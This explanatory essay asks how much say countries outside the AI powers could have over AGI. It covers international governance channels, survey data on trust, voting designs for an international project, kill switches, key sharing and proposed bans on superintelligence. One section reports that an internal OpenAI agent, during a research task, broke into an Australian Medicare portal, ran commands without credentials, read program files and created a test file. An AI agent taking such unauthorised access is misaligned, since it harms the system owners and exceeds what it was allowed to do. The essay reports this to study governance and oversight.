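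Some outsiders have more to bargain with over AGI than the Europeans had over satellites. The most advanced AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, while the United States could build communications satellites without foreign technology. This advantage might last only until the project had enough chips or its own factories, just as Britain's influence over the bomb faded once the Americans no longer needed British help. Nigeria has no such advantage because it supplies neither the chips nor the machines.

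Satellites also wear out. Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird, was designed to last 18 months, so members had to keep deciding what to build next, and countries that joined too late to influence one generation could influence a later one. An AGI's alignment target might last indefinitely, especially if the system was good at preserving it.

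## How much say do outsiders have over frontier AI today?

No company or country controls AGI in late 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models at or near the frontier, and the best Chinese models, many of which anyone can download, trail them by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. So a country that dislikes one company's terms can buy from another or run a downloaded model on its own machines.

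Outsiders can have a choice of AI suppliers without having a say in what those suppliers do. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) found that people use the phrase for four things: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions. These goals can conflict. For example, a drug-discovery tool could also help someone design toxins, so a public that shared in the decision might restrict access to the tool and distribute only the medicines. Chinese open-weight models let outsiders use and adapt AI, but the developers alone decide what to train and release. Still, a government with enough chips and engineers could retrain a downloaded model to follow its own alignment target.

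Few governments have many AI chips in their territory. In May 2025, by Epoch's estimate, the United States hosted about 75% of the computing performance of known AI clusters and China about 15%. Countries with the other 79% of the world's people hosted the remaining 10% or so. These figures are rough and already dated because the industry is growing so fast, and Epoch's data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total. They also show where the machines are, not who controls them, and a data centre in Malaysia may belong to an American company.

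### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Australia is about as well placed to influence frontier AI as an outsider can be, because it is rich, democratic and a close American ally. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

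OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

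| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
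| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry | 109 |

(Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

OpenAI knew about a security hole in an Australian government server for at least 29 days before it told Australia. It emailed an address for security tips from the public, where staff found the message about 35 hours later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Australia was also slow, taking nine more days to get the news to the prime minister's office. By then a minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's head of security planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement.

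Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear at the hearing on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent the email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He thought staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical people. He told the committee that OpenAI had since begun monitoring its training runs in real time and had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

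These are real improvements, but OpenAI made them voluntarily. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome a law on reporting breaches, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to report one.

Australia also depended on OpenAI to find out how far the problem went. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in September Albanese named three other government websites that the agents might have contacted, and his deputy thought the agents had taken only public information from them. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. Services Australia could search its own logs, but only OpenAI could search the records of OpenAI's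 past training runs, which it was doing with about 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

### What Australia could and couldn't require

Australia could shut its own portal, investigate, complain to Altman, and question executives who agreed to come. It had no law requiring OpenAI to report what its agents had done, and no AI regulator to inspect the model.

Its criminal law didn't fit the case well either. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that one relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, but an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't intend or know anything in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company had the intention or knowledge, which is very hard if nobody there directed or foresaw what the agent did. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory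 AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news summary compiled partly by AI, reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also claims that the agent broke no current law, though the Associated Press thought this was unclear.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which it has not published in full. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but the text is a little weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another suggestion,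 a new offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm. The legislation won't go to Parliament until 2027.

The standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). They would give Australia leverage over companies that want its customers, but much less over a company that stayed away, even though that company's agents could still reach Australian websites. Buying from a competitor wouldn't have helped in June, because Australia wasn't using the agent, which was taking part in an internal test.

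Copyright law has a similar limit. Australia refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from it, so they have to negotiate licences if they want to train models there on Australian books and music. But several rights holders' organisations accuse AI companies of having already trained overseas on Australian work without permission. Some of Australia's security agencies want frontier companies to train models in the country, because this would give the government "access and influence". They may be right, but Australia would first have to persuade the companies to come, and the companies have asked for changes to copyright law.

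Even the full set of proposals would mainly let Australia find out about harmful behaviour and punish it. OpenAI would still decide what its agents learn to do. A poorer country with fewer customers would probably struggle to get even that much influence.

### Who can decide what

Other outsiders have a handful of channels, most of them new.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
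| EU AI Act | EU institutions and member states | Conditions for selling a model in the EU, with fines and bans |
| White House accord | The US president and six American companies | Voluntary promises on the companies' internal controls |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Whatever both agree to |
| UN Security Council | 15 states, five with a veto | Binding orders to UN members, if nobody vetoes them |
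| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | The content of its reports |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Nothing binding |

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model, order it off the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If a developer finds it easier to have one safety process than two, people outside the EU may also benefit from these rules, though they had no part in making them.

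The Act also has gaps that would matter for a controlling AGI project. It excludes military use and, generally, research and testing before a model goes on sale. The agent in the Medicare portal was running an unreleased model, so the Act might not have covered it even if the portal had been French. A ban on European sales would also not affect a project that worked only for its host government.

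The White House accord has less force. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press describes the agreement that Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce these promises. A good auditor might well prevent accidents that would hurt foreigners, but it wouldn't give foreigners any say. American voters have a say only through the president.

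The talks between the United States and China could change much more. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), from the news site Axios, covers the plan that followed a September summit, including a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two countries host about 90% of the computing performance that Epoch measured. An agreement to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions would make everyone safer, but the two governments could also agree to stop other countries from training frontier models, and the 191 UN members outside the talks would have no vote on either.

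Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September, but the Council took no action that day. It can issue orders that bind every UN member, and ten of its seats rotate among countries without a veto. However, the United States and China can each block any order, so the Council is unlikely to restrain an AGI project that either of them hosts.

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, with at most two from any country. They summarise evidence but do not recommend policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

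In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, and seven rich countries that had joined them all. That count is out of date because every UN member can now attend the Global Dialogue. But countries have mainly gained the right to attend, and the channels that include the most countries have the least power to decide anything. A newer count of participants would therefore make outsiders look more influential than they are.

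### When companies ask the public

AI companies have sometimes consulted the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. That year Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2025 OpenAI compared its rules for its models with the views of more than 1,000 people in several countries. It adopted some of the changes they favoured, postponed others and rejected the rest.

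A thousand people are enough to measure opinion fairly well, so who takes part matters more than how many. A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 41 Americans, whereas Anthropic's exercise included only Americans. In each case the company also chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

More elaborate procedures might not change this. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks such a board can make decisions less arbitrary and force a company to give reasons. It can justify how Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta should have so much power over speech. Similarly, a project that held excellent consultations about its alignment target would still need to explain why it was entitled to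 choose the target. Abiri thinks companies can't solve this problem by themselves, and that public law has to bind their rulebooks and give the people affected a way to contest and shape them.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

The best recent evidence on whom people would want in charge comes from a Pew survey in 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). Pew interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by phone in 13 countries, face to face in ten, and through an online panel in Australia. It also surveyed 3,605 Americans in March. Pew asked people how much they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. The report combines "a lot of" and "some" trust into one category, and "not too much" and none into another.

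| Regulator | Trust | Distrust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% | 12% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| United States | 37% | 48% | 11% |
| China | 27% | 60% | 13% |

These figures are medians, and the differences between countries were large. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while most European publics broadly distrusted it, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*. Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans were more likely to trust China than distrust it, but only 7% of Japanese and 13% of Americans trusted it. The EU did better partly because the sample included nine of its member countries, where the median was 54%, compared with 48% in the other countries.

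People's trust in a government to regulate AI closely followed their general opinion of that government. In Turkey, for example, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Trust also varied with political leaning. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left.

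Many respondents also knew little about AI. In India, 71% had a lot of trust in their country's ability to regulate it, though only 46% had heard or read even a little about it. They may have been expressing general confidence in their government, which is weak evidence about AI policy in particular.

Results also vary by survey. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, as dev.ua summarises it, puts Americans' trust in their own government to regulate AI at 31%, compared with Pew's 44%. Pew finished its interviews more than a year before Australians learned about the Medicare breach, so trust in the United States may have fallen since.

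### Trust and the right to decide

Pew asked about competence, but someone can believe that a government would regulate AI well and still deny that it has any right to regulate AI for her.

Greece and Nigeria show that trust in a government can differ widely from its authority to govern. Only 22% of Greeks trusted Greece to regulate AI, fewer than trusted the EU, but Greece's parliament is still entitled to make Greek law because Greeks elected it. Most Nigerians trusted the United States, but Nigeria has never authorised the United States to govern it. Greeks who distrust their government can vote it out, whereas Nigerians who lost trust in a controlling American project could report this in a Pew survey but could not vote the project out.

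Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean something closer to what surveys measure, a widespread belief among the people subject to a power that it is exercised rightfully. This belief is different from satisfaction with results. He points out that social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, yet the public still came to question why a few companies should set the rules. People could also question the authority of a perfectly benevolent AI.

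If legitimacy means actually having the right to rule, believing that an authority has that right isn't enough to make it legitimate, because people can be wrong. But Abiri argues that people's willingness to comply depends on whether they recognise an authority as rightful, so a host nation that most of the world distrusted would probably have to rely more on threats.

He thinks law can encourage this recognition in three ways: by having the rules made by institutions that people already regard as their own, by giving reasons in a familiar form, and by letting people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer. When a company publishes its alignment target in plain language, it gives outsiders something like those familiar reasons. Outsiders mostly lack the other two, since a Peruvian who objects to the target can't vote on it or appeal it.

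A survey could better measure whether people think a body has rightful authority by asking whether they would accept a decision they strongly opposed if the United States, China, the EU or a UN body made it. Some of the Nigerians who trust American regulators might say no, and some of the Greeks who distrust their own might say yes.

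## Which arrangements would give outsiders a say, and how much?

Most proposals for an international AGI project are too general to show how votes would be divided. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is an exception because it includes a draft treaty. Its author calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium whose weighted votes and temporary rules it borrows, and expects many of the details to be wrong. They are still worth examining because small details determine whether outsiders could ever block a decision.

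### Nine founders

The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Together they have about 760 million people, or 9% of humanity. The plan leaves out Taiwan to make China more likely to join later. The author admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

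Votes depend on equity in the project. The United States gets 52% and the other eight founders get 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member. These countries share half of this 10% equally and the other half in proportion to population. The remaining 23% is for sale. Companies and individuals may buy some of it, but their shares carry no votes.

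A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States would win them even if everyone else voted no. This is deliberate, as Forethought describes the core of the plan as giving other countries meaningful influence over a small number of decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. These major decisions include the alignment target, the release of model weights and the deployment of new systems, and they need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

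The United States has 52% of the votes, which isn't enough to pass a major decision alone. The nine founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If they all agreed, they could choose an alignment target that every other country opposed. To block it, the other countries would have to buy all the shares on sale, vote together and win over at least one founder. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% by population, any of them except New Zealand would have enough votes to complete the block.

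Moving half a percentage point from the founders to the other countries would remove the need for a founder's help, but outsiders would still have to buy the shares. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the project raised that much, a 23% share would cost $230 billion. Peru could not afford a good part of that, though China could.

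### What happens if companies buy the shares

If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The American share of the votes would then be 52/77, or 67.5%, which passes the two-thirds threshold without anyone else's votes. The result also depends on whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes.

| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | US share of votes | All founders' share |
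|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies and individuals | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies and individuals | No | 77.6% | 100% |

When companies hold the shares, the only remaining check on the United States is the rule that six founders must agree. The plan's summary includes that rule, but the draft treaty's voting clause omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that clause, the United States could choose the alignment target alone. It could also amend the treaty alone, because amendments are listed as major decisions.

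This could easily happen at the start. The project would sell the 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs, and unsold shares presumably carry no votes. The United States might therefore have its largest share of the votes when the project chooses its first alignment target.

The draft treaty leaves unclear whether the 10% carries votes. It makes votes proportional to equity and denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that countries in good standing can vote. But it also lists influence over decisions as an extra benefit of membership, and promises non-members only a fraction of the profits. The summary gives board seats to countries that contributed more than 1% of the investment, and a country that was given its shares has invested nothing.

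If the 10% carries votes, India would have about 1% of the total, Nigeria 0.19% and Peru 0.05%. Each American would have about 114 times as much voting weight as the average person in the countries that share the 10%. Under the all-affected principle, a 52% share for the United States would be fair only if each American had about 25 times as much at stake as each person elsewhere.

The plan fares no better under the all-subjected principle. Countries that train large models without permission lose access to AI trade, and the threat of this coerces any country that has come to depend on the project's systems. The project also decides whether a country is still in good standing, which counts as a major decision. The founders could therefore take away a country's votes, its income and the project's promise to respect its sovereignty at the same time.

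One possible fix, borrowed from company law, would let the United States keep its 52%. A company often can't change the rights of one class of shares unless the holders of that class approve in a separate vote. Countries in good standing could likewise vote separately on the alignment target, on treaty amendments and on the rules for losing good standing. That would give 91% of humanity a veto on those three crucial matters. The United States might refuse, but it would give up less than in a world vote and would keep control of everything else.

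### Buying a say

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would let outsiders gain influence by buying shares. One or more companies would develop AGI under their host government's rules, and people, pension funds and governments anywhere could invest. Bostrom thinks property rights are better tested than any new institution, and that foreign elites who own part of a company will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Because the present system is already fairly close to this model, he also uses the model to argue against nationalising AI.

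His main argument about fairness is that an American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the models using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If all Americans controlled a project equally and nobody else had any control, the coefficient would be 0.96. So even very unequal shareholding looks slightly more equal than national control.

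Intelsat for AGI would do better than either by the same measure. Its Gini coefficient would be about 0.80 if companies bought the shares on sale, the 10% carried votes, and citizens of each country had equal influence over their government's votes. But under those assumptions, the United States could win every ordinary vote and pass the two-thirds threshold alone. A Gini coefficient measures how widely votes are spread, including votes that can never change a result. Bostrom's comparison is therefore better evidence about who would share the profits than about who would share control.

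Bostrom also considers three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, and stresses that the numbers are only illustrative. Anyone might buy the first class, while the other two could be limited to citizens of countries that accept certain AI rules, with the most powerful shares going to key parties. If the company issued 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third, the 10 most powerful shares would carry about 85% of the votes, and the 900 that anyone could buy would carry less than 8%.

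Even with equal shares, poor people would have little influence. If the company were worth $2 trillion, an equal stake for each person alive would cost $244. That is about a day's income for the average American and three months' income in a country where the average is $1,000 a year. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternatives would give them. He suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf and that, ideally, even a UN-controlled fund could do so.

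Such a fund would be a real improvement if it held voting shares and the world's people had some control over how it voted. Ordinary funds often don't give their savers that control. By Bostrom's figures, three American asset managers control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He compares these managers to elected representatives, but savers usually choose a fund for its returns and fees, and a person with a thousand times the savings has a thousand times the influence.

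The host government could also overrule the shareholders. In Bostrom's American example, the government could forbid the company to deploy a product or to develop more advanced models. For defence companies, it can already cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes. Bostrom wants the United States to promise not to nationalise the company, and he would spread data centres across several countries to make the company harder to seize.

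The model's main advantage is self-determination, since each country could regulate AI products within its own borders and refuse entry to a company that broke its rules. If several companies competed, Peru could also change suppliers. If a single company dominated, which Bostrom also allows for, Peru's regulators would have the same legal powers but might be unable to use them, because the country would have no comparable supplier to turn to.

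### The United Nations, or an assembly chosen by lot

A project under the UN would include nearly every government. Forethought grants that this would be more legitimate than a coalition of democracies and more likely to include China, but expects it to be harder to achieve, to require more concessions to authoritarian countries, and to stall in the Security Council. Bostrom adds that no international organisation runs a frontier AI project, and that a staff from nearly 200 countries would make it very hard to keep the technology secret.

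Any UN project would also need a voting rule. With one vote per country, a state of fewer than 3.4 million people would have more than 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought puts the number of such countries at around 100, though only about 60 UN members are that small. If votes were weighted by population, the Chinese government would vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who couldn't remove it, and India and China together would have 35% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

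An assembly chosen by lot would avoid relying on governments. In 2021, a Global Assembly of 100 people chosen by lottery discussed climate change, but governments had no duty to follow its conclusions. A larger assembly could have the power to approve or reject an AGI project's alignment target. If it had 1,000 members, about 178 would come from India and about four from Peru. It would represent the world's opinions much better than a board of founders, and richer people would not get extra seats.

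Still, each person would have only a one in 8.2 million chance of a seat, and those not selected would have to accept the judgement of people they never chose. Small peoples would rarely have a member unless the rules reserved places for them. A given assembly would have a 1.6% chance of including no Peruvians, while an Amazonian community of 2,000 people would have a member in only about one assembly in 4,100. Members from authoritarian countries might also be afraid to vote as they wished.

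| Design | Do all affected people have a say? | Do all subjected people have a say? | Does each people control its own affairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | 91% of people have at most a third of the votes | Perhaps not, depending on the 10% | By a promise that depends on good standing |
| Open Global Investment | In proportion to their money | Only if they own voting shares | Yes, if they can manage without the company |
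| UN project, one vote per country | Through governments, some of them unelected | Also through governments | States are well protected, but peoples without a state are not |
| Assembly chosen by lot | Their views are represented, but few take part | They have an equal chance of a seat | Not unless its powers are limited |

None of these designs satisfies both principles and also protects self-determination. The UN and the assembly come closest to including everyone, but the country hosting the project seems to have little reason to hand over its most valuable technology to either. An assembly that approved only the alignment target might be more acceptable, particularly if governments or companies kept control of research and security.

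### Switches and keys

Outsiders might get more protection from limits on what the project can do than from a small share of its votes. Forethought's draft treaty includes one such limit, that the AGI should not be loyal to any single country or person. A Peruvian would benefit from that rule even without a vote in the project.

The plan also guards against the United States taking over the project. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all these countries would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, an online copy of the same plan, acknowledges in its footnotes that the United States might not accept this. It suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

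If any one founder could shut down everything, a single mistake or extortion attempt could stop the project. Suppose each of the nine has a 2% chance a year of pressing its switch by mistake or to extort something. The chance that at least one does so is then about 17% a year. Bostrom describes a system that avoids this, in which each country uses a cryptographic key to send regular signed messages to the data centres. The centres keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries hold keys and the centres need four messages, the project stops when six or more countries stay silent.

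This mechanism doesn't limit the keys to founders. If there were 30 keys, outsiders held 12 of them and the centres needed 19 messages, the outsiders could halt the project by acting together. They still couldn't run the AGI themselves, which might make the arrangement easier for the host nation to accept.

A shutdown key would lose much of its value as countries came to depend on the system. After ten years, Peru might be unable to use its key without switching off its own hospitals. The keys would also have to cover every data centre that could run the AGI. A project that could build new centres in secret, or copy its AGI to machines without the switches, could ignore everyone's keys.

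Splitting the model weights would guard against some of that copying. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six of the nine would have to cooperate to decrypt them. *My favourite version* mentions a method called Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose any two of three people should be able to recover a secret number, 7. Each person gets one point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. If the line is *y* = 7 + 4*x*, the points could be (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, but one point alone reveals nothing about the number because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require six people, you use a curve that takes six points to determine.

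This protects the weights only in storage. A data centre has to decrypt them to run the system, so whoever controls the building and its chips may be able to copy them then. The protection also gives nothing to anyone outside the founding group. According to a discussion under an online copy of Forethought's report on Intelsat, the original consortium shared all its technical information with its members, while an AGI version might share only some of its own.

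### Money without a vote

Suppose the project made a profit of $10 trillion a year and paid out 10% of it to the countries in good standing, half in equal shares per country and half in proportion to population. If all 184 UN members outside the founding group qualified, each would get $2.7 billion plus $67 per person. Peru would get about $5 billion a year, or roughly $147 per person. Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, would get more than $270,000 per person, and India would get $69.

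These payments could do a lot of good, especially if AGI destroyed many countries' export industries. They would also give the project power over the governments that relied on them, because it could declare that a country was no longer in good standing. A permanent legal right to the income would be better, but only if a court could enforce it against the project.

Countries might also sell their shares too soon. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes how Russia in the 1990s gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A poor government in a debt crisis might do the same with its AGI shares. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also stop the country from raising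 money when it badly needed it.

The sovereignty guarantee also depends on a country's good standing, which gives the project an excuse to revoke it. The project may need some way to punish dangerous AI training, but it could cut off a country's access to chips without reserving the right to overthrow its government.

### Early, or never

Someone has to be able to enforce all of these limits, and other countries will lose most of their leverage once the project can make its own chips and defend itself. Forethought suggests that a few democracies form a bloc before negotiating with the United States, because they would have more bargaining power that way.

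*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* explains why a leading country might still agree to share power if it negotiates early enough. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and are competing for complete dominance. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both value every tenfold increase in resources equally. A country with a probability *p* of winning then values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 10,000<sup>*p*</sup> units.

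| Leader's chance of winning | Smallest guaranteed amount it would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 |
| 99% | 9,120 |
| 100% | 10,000 |

At even odds, both countries would much rather have 5,000 units each than take a gamble worth 100. A country prefers the gamble to an even split once its chance of winning is above about 92%. A country that is sure to win has no selfish reason to share anything. Forethought therefore expects countries to make such deals "early, or never".

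This argument helps China much more than Peru. Peru has no chance of winning the race, so the leader doesn't reduce its own risk by sharing with Peru. The United States and China could take 5,000 units each and leave out the other 79% of humanity. Outsiders with no chance of winning would need to offer something else, such as minerals, markets, engineers or political support, while the leaders still wanted it.

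Even an early deal would need enforcement later, because the winner would gain by breaking it. Forethought discusses several ways to enforce one. The two powers could keep their capabilities roughly equal and punish small violations, as arms-control treaties have tried to do. They could build AI systems that enforced the agreement even against the country that built them, or create a joint military force controlled by such systems. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work, but warns that a country might acquire decisive technology in secret, and that leaders might not trust untried enforcement methods.

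*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would control computing resources, with several states able to deter one another from breaking away. This seems more robust than relying on one project's promises. But outsiders who couldn't deter anyone would still depend on those who could, much as non-nuclear states depend on the nuclear powers to restrain one another.

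The problem of timing is worst for arrangements with time limits. Forethought's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The delay is meant to let people decide when they understand the problem better and have AGI to help them think about it. But according to the paper on early deals, the stronger side will dictate the terms when a temporary agreement ends, and both sides may race to be in that position. Five years after AGI, the project might be so far ahead that outsiders would have to rely on its generosity.

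Countries could avoid some of this by agreeing in advance who would make the later decision and what would happen if they failed to agree. If the existing rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the strongest member would have good reason to delay. A treaty could instead reduce the host nation's share of the votes each year until the countries reached a settlement. Shutdown keys could support this rule, because other countries could stop sending the messages that keep the data centres running if the host ignored it. The rule would work only as long as the keys did, but it would give the host a reason to negotiate.

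Forethought has also proposed holding a convention shortly before the crucial period. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Outsiders would then know more than they do now and would still have some leverage. But a month is very short, given that the talks on Intelsat's permanent rules took 27 months. A month might be enough to approve treaties that countries had already drafted.

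### Asking before building

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, would have the public decide before anyone built superintelligence. It calls for a ban on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, organised the statement, and its list of open letters appears to show about 134,000 signatures (Future of Life Institute).

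Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* lists signatories as different as the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That describes the statement's demand for scientific consensus better than its demand for public buy-in, which would apply even if everyone agreed that the system was safe.

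The main attraction for outsiders is that, by default, nobody builds a superintelligence unless the world agrees on who should control it. A company or country that wants to go ahead has to persuade the public. Without this default, outsiders would have to persuade a project that is already more powerful than they are.

But the statement doesn't say whose buy-in counts. The polling released with it covered adults in the United States, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. In that polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Even if every American came to support building superintelligence, they would be only 4% of the people it would affect. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 also demands public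 buy-in, and The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) cites a survey of Americans in support of it.

Counting buy-in worldwide would be fairer, but somebody would still have to decide whether 51% was enough and whether a large majority in Asia could outweigh opposition in Africa. The public might approve the building of a superintelligence but have no say in its alignment target. A vote on a specific target, with rules for changing it later, would give people much more control than a vote on whether to build one.

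A ban would also affect everyone. If superintelligence could cure a disease, people dying of it could lose a great deal from a delay, so under the all-affected principle they should have a say in whether to impose a ban. Some of them would be Peruvians and Nigerians whom the ban is meant to protect. Their interest in a cure has to be weighed against the risks of extinction and of losing control over their own governments, and they might not all choose the same way.

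The ban would also need enforcement. Superintelligence is a later stage than AGI, so a project could gain control of the world's AI without breaking the ban and then be strong enough to ignore the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that they believe would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective and say the political will for it does not yet exist.

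Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban reached Parliament on 8 September 2026. Miotti, who runs a group that campaigns for such a ban, also reports that two American legislators have announced a similar bill. Later that month, several world leaders called for restraint at the UN. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

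One option is the treaty proposed in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, which would cover, among other things, whether and on what conditions to build AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. Countries usually begin a framework convention by agreeing on general aims and a way of making decisions, and add detailed rules later. This would suit outsiders fairly well, because they could secure a place in the negotiations before anyone knew the final terms. It would help them much less if the countries with the leading AI companies stayed out.
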